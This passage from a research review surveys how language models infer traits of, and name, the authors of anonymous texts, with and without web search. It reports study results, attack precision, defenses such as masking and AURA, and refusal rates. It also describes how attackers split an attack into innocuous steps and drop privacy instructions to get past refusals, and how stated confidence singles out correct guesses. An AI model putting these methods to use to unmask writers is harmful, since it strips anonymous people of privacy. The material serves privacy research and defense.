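Li, Wen and Li (2026) provide a harder test in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, although it measures whether an attacker can name the person, not whether it can infer traits. They took 53 interview transcripts whose speakers an earlier attack had identified, and gave anonymized versions to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search. Depending on the model, the attacker could still identify 26 to 40 speakers after name removal, and 10 to 12 after repeated rewriting with the method of Staab and colleagues. That method still gave substantial protection against newer models, but about a fifth of the speakers remained exposed. This may be partly because it targets only eight traits, while an interview can contain other identifying details, such as an unusual project.

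Better models help both defenders and attackers, but they help attackers more when a post is already published. Users can rewrite future posts with newer models, but anyone who kept a copy of a post rewritten with GPT-4 and published in 2024 can try again to infer the author's traits with each new release.

### Tests on newer models

Attribute inference has received little attention compared with memorization. *Position* (2025), a survey of research on privacy and language models, found that indirect inference of this kind accounted for 5.8 percent of published work.

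Some newer studies also use older models. *GraphProfiler* (2026) tests a new way of building profiles from posts, using SynthPAI and 93,591 comments by 208 real Reddit users. It runs every method on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Using one model is the right design for comparing methods, but it can't show what a 2026 model would infer.

*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) uses a newer model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and scores what it infers about people from their conversations. About 67 percent of its inferences about where a person lives received high scores, compared with 45 percent of those about family composition. These figures can't be compared with GPT-4's 86 percent for location in 2023, because the newer study uses conversations instead of Reddit posts and a graded scale instead of right and wrong. The conversations had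 not been anonymized.

The 2023 and 2024 scores are therefore best read as a minimum for what a capable model can infer from similar posts, if it answers. Refusals were rare in the Reddit experiment. Google's models declined 10.7 percent of the requests and Anthropic's declined 2.8 percent. Sensitive subjects such as domestic violence seem to have triggered many of Google's refusals.

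## Naming the writer of an anonymous text, with and without web search

Some recent models can name the writer of an anonymous text, not just guess traits such as age or job. Desai and colleagues showed five models 15,136 anonymous peer reviews, one at a time, and Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5 percent of them without searching the web. Web search helps most with people the model can't identify from memory. In a test on synthetic interviews about real people, two open-weight models named at most 28 percent of the speakers from memory and 47 to 48 percent with search. These results are evidence about newer models, but they don't show how success changes with model size, because the parameter counts of the strongest models are unknown.

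### One text and one prompt

The prompt contains one text and asks for the author's name, a list of clues and a confidence between 0 and 1. The model has no web access, no list of candidates and no other writing samples. Desai and colleagues mostly queried the models directly instead of through a chat app or programming tool. In an early run, Claude Code had quoted the account owner's email address when it attributed a text the owner had written.

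The largest test used reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote which. One of the paper's authors, who had been a program chair of the conference, ran this test alone so that his colleagues would not see the reviews.

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author. It leaves out refusals and unusable replies.

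| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Unpublished reviews by six volunteers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Research papers (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
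| Reddit comments (exact username) | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

Picking one of the 3,342 ICML reviewers at random would be right 0.03 percent of the time. Abbreviated first names and missing middle names count as matches in the ICML scores. With exact matching, Fable's score falls to 50.2 percent.

The models score low on the journal reviews partly because AI wrote many of them. A detection program flagged 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the author of only 1 to 4 percent of those. Excluding the flagged reviews raises Fable's score to 39.3 percent.

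### What the models remember

The models can't have memorized the ICML reviews, because the reviews were never online. The stories, papers, journal reviews and Reddit comments all appeared after the release of Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and Fable's knowledge cutoff is June 2026. The models must therefore have relied on what they had learned about the writers from other texts.

Some of that knowledge is about who works on which topics. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers and asked for two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12 percent of the papers. This rose to 53 percent when it had the title and abstract, and to 76 percent when it had the full text and was asked who had written the paper. Knowing the topic helps much less with journal reviews, because many people could have reviewed the same paper. Opus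 5.5 named the reviewer 2 percent of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and 28.4 percent from the review itself.

Reviewers sometimes reveal who they are by citing their own work. Fable named 80 percent of the journal reviewers who did this and 17 percent of those who didn't. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so removing these citations would protect few people.

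Opus 5.5 can also imitate some of the people it recognizes. Researchers gave it only a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that person's style, and then asked it who had written them. For 45 percent of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had identified from real comments, it named the imitated person for at least one of the two imitations. It named none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor had identified.

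### Who is easiest to recognize

A writer's risk of being identified depends mainly on how much information the model already has about them. Desai and colleagues counted each Reddit user's posts and comments in the same forum over an earlier 12-month period. The table gives the percentage of comments that each model attributed correctly.

| Earlier posts and comments | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
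| None | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 1–50 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| 51–200 | 33.1 | 18.4 |
| 201–500 | 53.6 | 29.0 |
| More than 500 | 68.9 | 36.0 |

Success also varied by forum. Fable named the writers of 79 percent of comments in a forum about the C++ programming language, but only 13 percent in a forum for anthropology questions. Active users contributed more comments to the test, so the overall score of 31 percent slightly overstates the risk to a typical user. Fable named 26 percent of the users at least once.

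The best predictor of whether a model would identify a writer was its rating, from 0 to 3, of how familiar the writer's name was. Fable identified the writers of none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76 percent of those by people it rated 3. In random pairs of one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified and one it didn't, the identified account was the more familiar about 89 percent of the time and the more active in posting 78 percent of the time. Someone worried about being recognized could therefore get a rough idea of their risk by asking a model about their username.

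More reasoning mostly helps the model identify writers it has learned a little about. The next table gives Fable's accuracy, in percent, on Reddit comments at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Familiarity with the account | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| A little familiar | 8.0 | 6.7 | 18.0 | 38.2 |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
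| Very familiar | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

The second row covers only about 20 accounts, so its exact figures are uncertain. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on slightly familiar accounts. Desai and colleagues compare this to factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than common ones.

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable named the author of 14 percent of the stories under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000 words, but each group had only about 30 stories. The longer stories may also have had better-known authors.

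### How an attacker can tell which answers are right

Fable's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well, which makes the answers more useful to an attacker. Across the four public collections, Fable was right 27 percent of the time overall and 87 percent of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25 percent. These more confident answers made up a quarter of the total and contained about 80 percent of all the names it got right. Only 0.3 percent of all its answers gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80 percent or more.

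This doesn't work with every model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported an average confidence of 43 percent and was right 5 percent of the time.

Repeating the question is another way to check an answer. Desai and colleagues ran Fable five times on the Reddit comments. It gave the same answer all five times for 404 comments, and 310 of those answers (77 percent) were right.

### Newer models, but not necessarily larger ones

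On Reddit comments, accuracy rose from 16.8 percent with Opus 5.5 to 31.1 percent with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released seven weeks later. The gain is far too large to be chance. Each model ran at its default reasoning effort, high for Fable and medium for Opus, but this difference probably explains little of the gain. Raising Opus to high effort increased its accuracy by only half a percentage point on accounts at least slightly familiar to it.

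The gain is harder to attribute to the later release date. Fable and Opus are separate product lines, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 three weeks before Opus 5.5. Desai and colleagues didn't test Fable 5.1 on naming people, so the advantage might come from the Fable line rather than the newer version. Fable might also be the larger model.

Comparisons with other companies' models don't show a steady rise either. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon are newer than Opus 5.5 but named fewer ICML reviewers. Google's later Gemini 4 Carbon beat Argon by about two points on both Reddit comments and journal reviews, but the two were within about a point of each other on stories, papers and the volunteers' reviews.

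Desai and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 across 61 models between a general index of model capability and accuracy at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. That is a different task from naming people, on which they tested only six models.

### Hiding behind a paraphrase

A writer could have a model rephrase a text before posting it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to make the style harder to recognize while keeping the content the same. The table gives the percentage of authors named before and after, averaged over two rewrites.

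| Texts | Opus 5.5: before | After | Argon: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' reviews | 41 | 16 | 41 | 15 |
| Journal reviews | 21 | 15 | 24 | 15 |
| Reddit comments | 17 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Stories | 20 | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Research papers | 35 | 31 | 32 | 25 |

Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the topic, which is often enough to identify a paper's authors. Paraphrasing also gave well-known writers little protection. Of the 34 stories whose writers Opus 5.5 knew best, it attributed 32 correctly before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 after. The researchers didn't test paraphrases against Fable, the strongest model, so how well paraphrasing protects against it is unknown.

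Deleting old posts doesn't help against existing models, because what they learned from those posts stays in their weights.

### What web search adds

A model that can search the web can also identify people it never learned about in training. The first demonstrations used real interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had a model look for publications that matched the projects scientists described. Of 125 scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and Li linked six of those interviews to specific publications. Some were dissertations, which have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to that group. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

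Li notified Anthropic a day after the release and suggested taking the data down. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their interviews published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to deanonymize the same collection. Their system proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about past research, and the researchers judged nine correct. No one has confirmed the matches with the participants, so the true count is uncertain.

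Both studies chose scientists who discussed their research, and published research is unusually easy to find. Wen and Li later searched for all 1,250 professionals. Their first pass gave a confident answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of these the model had found Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. They found 43 matches (3.4 percent) that held up over repeated runs.

### Why high precision may not carry over

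Lermen and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. Given a summary of each person's posts, a search agent named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 incorrectly, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

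These people had chosen to reveal who they were, so they may also have posted more about themselves than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate the share of people found. They expect the risk of a wrong guess to carry over better to real attacks, but even then the share of names that are right can fall sharply. In a simplified version of their formula,

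precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of targets who can be found at all, t is the share of those whom the attack names correctly, m is the share of those whom it mistakes for someone else, and f is the share of the remaining targets for whom it names anyone.

In the Hacker News test, π was 1, t was 0.67 and m was 0.07, which gives the 90 percent precision. If only one target in ten could be found, and the attack named somebody for 10 percent of the others, precision would fall to about 41 percent.

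An attacker can make up for this by answering only when very sure. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves. They estimate that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the attack could find about 9 percent of the matches while being right 90 percent of the time.

### Measuring the gain from search

To measure how much web search contributes, Wen and Li created 822 synthetic interviews about real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. GPT-5.4-mini used facts from those pages to write interviews about AI at work, and reviewers removed the direct identifiers. People asked to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3 percent of the time, no better than chance.

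Without search, the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified 15 to 28 percent of the speakers, while GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8 percent. With search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash each gained at least 19 percentage points and reached 47 to 48 percent, level with the best commercial models in the test.

With search, the models also made high-confidence claims more often. Kimi K3 made them for 12 percent of the interviews without search and 39 percent with it. In both cases, more than 93 percent of these claims were correct.

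Wen and Li checked whether a model searched for the right name before any result had mentioned it, which would mean it had guessed the name first and used the search to confirm it. Kimi K3 did this in 22.4 percent of all interviews and found the name in the results first in another 19.1 percent. With search off, it still identified 81 percent of the interviewees in the first group, but only 25 percent in the second. GLM-5.3 Flash showed the same pattern. About half of the successful identifications with search therefore began with information already in the model, and removing web pages about a person would not prevent these identifications.

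The main obstacle was finding the right page. When the person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91 percent of the time, but even the best model retrieved the name for only 53 percent of the interviews. More searching didn't reliably help. The five best setups scored within 1.3 points of each other, although the slowest took six times as long as the fastest.

The risk of being named varied greatly by occupation. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51 percent of the professors and 6 percent of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications together usually identify one person, while an actor shares each film with a large cast.

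Everyone in the test that produced the 48 percent had a public profile, and the interviews drew on it, so the figure does not measure the risk to an ordinary interviewee. The 3.4 percent for Anthropic's real interviews is closer to the risk for a broad group of professionals, but it came from GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and counts only matches that passed strict checks.

### Defenses against an attacker who can search

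Wen and Li tested five ways of changing interview text, using 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker. Because of this selection, the identification rates before any changes are much higher than in the full set. The table gives the percentage of speakers identified. The average covers 12 model set-ups, one of them without search.

| Treatment | Average | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort |
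|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| Names and similar details masked with Presidio | 62.0 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Risky passages paraphrased | 48.4 | 71.3 | 72.7 |
| Risky passages removed | 35.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Details replaced with false ones | 34.2 | 56.6 | 46.2 |

At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3 percent of the interviews after masking. The combination of a job, a project and a time period can be enough to identify someone.

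The researchers trained a small open-weight model to find the risky passages, using records of earlier attacks that included what the attackers had searched for. Removing the passages it marked, which made up 2.6 percent of the text, worked much better than masking.

False details also worked well on average, but several reasoning models detected contradictions with the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors, and kept the right name. False details also make the text less reliable for research and could lead an attacker to an innocent person. When the right name was in the search results but a model chose a wrong answer, it named another specific person 82 percent of the time.

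Li and colleagues tested both protection and usefulness on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews. Their method, AURA, first uses a model with web search to find details that could expose the speaker. It then masks those passages, writes several vaguer replacements, and keeps the version that reveals least. The table shows how many of the 53 speakers each attacker still identified. The last column gives the share of the interview's information that a judging model could still recover. This information is counted in pairs, each made up of one fact about the speaker and one about what they said.

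| Treatment | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6 |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5 |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0 |
| Repeated rewriting (Staab and colleagues) | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3 |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 140 per token | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3 |
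| Differential privacy, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The detailed instructions protected the speakers less than the short instructions did, possibly because the detailed ones also listed what to preserve. Differential privacy stopped every attack at ε = 10 but left nothing useful.

AURA protected speakers better than repeated rewriting and kept more information, but against GPT-5.4-mini the difference between 7 and 12 speakers could be due to chance. AURA's advantage seems to come mostly from choosing what to hide for each interview. When AURA covered only the eight traits that the repeated rewriting targets, the same Qwen version left between 3 and 12 speakers exposed. The test doesn't show how well AURA would protect speakers against late-2026 models such as Fable 5.2, and it offers no formal guarantee.

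Rewriting may protect a writer even less when the attacker has many earlier texts by the same person. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* that rewriting tools hardly reduced the chance of linking anonymous chatbot conversations to their users. However, their attack compares numerical summaries of the texts instead of prompting a model.

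### How often models refuse

Models seldom refused in most of these tests. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models that Desai and colleagues tested, but for under 2 percent of the texts. Including replies that only called the author "anonymous," Fable gave no name for 6.9 percent of the texts and Opus for 6.0 percent. Li and colleagues saw no refusals from their three attackers. Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 33 scientists, and it refused or gave no name 22 times, but they don't report how many of these were refusals.

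The set-up can matter more than the model. In a separate test on 500 Reddit comments, Fable refused between 3 and 89 percent of the requests, depending on the wording and on how the researchers accessed it. When it refused, it most often said that naming the wrong person could cause harm.

Refusals are also hard to enforce, because the separate steps of an attack, such as summarizing a text or looking for a publication, are ordinary requests. Li concludes that this limits what refusals can prevent, as do Lermen and colleagues.

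There is no clear evidence that newer models refuse more often on their own. Fable and Opus refused about as rarely as Anthropic's 2023 models did on a different task, inferring traits from Reddit comments. Newer models do tend to be better at following an explicit instruction to protect privacy. Wen and Li added such an instruction to the prompt for the 143 interviews. The table shows how many times each model still named someone, rightly or wrongly, and how often the speaker's real name appeared in its search results.

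| Model | Named someone (of 143) | Real name in search results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 139 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 135 | 29 |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 132 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 51 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72 | 67 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 19 | 71 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 0 | 18 |

Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 Mini, both from April 2025, almost always ignored the instruction. But release date doesn't fully explain how often models followed it. GPT-5 Mini followed it far more often with high reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.7 Flash named someone in half of the interviews, while the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did.

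A reply that withholds the speaker's name can still expose them. Among cases where a model named nobody, the real name had already appeared in its search results 37 percent of the time. In 58 percent of cases where it named nobody, the reply still described the person, sometimes with their employer and field of research, which a reader could search for. The instruction may help a company keep its own assistant from identifying people by accident, but an attacker who writes the prompt would leave it out.
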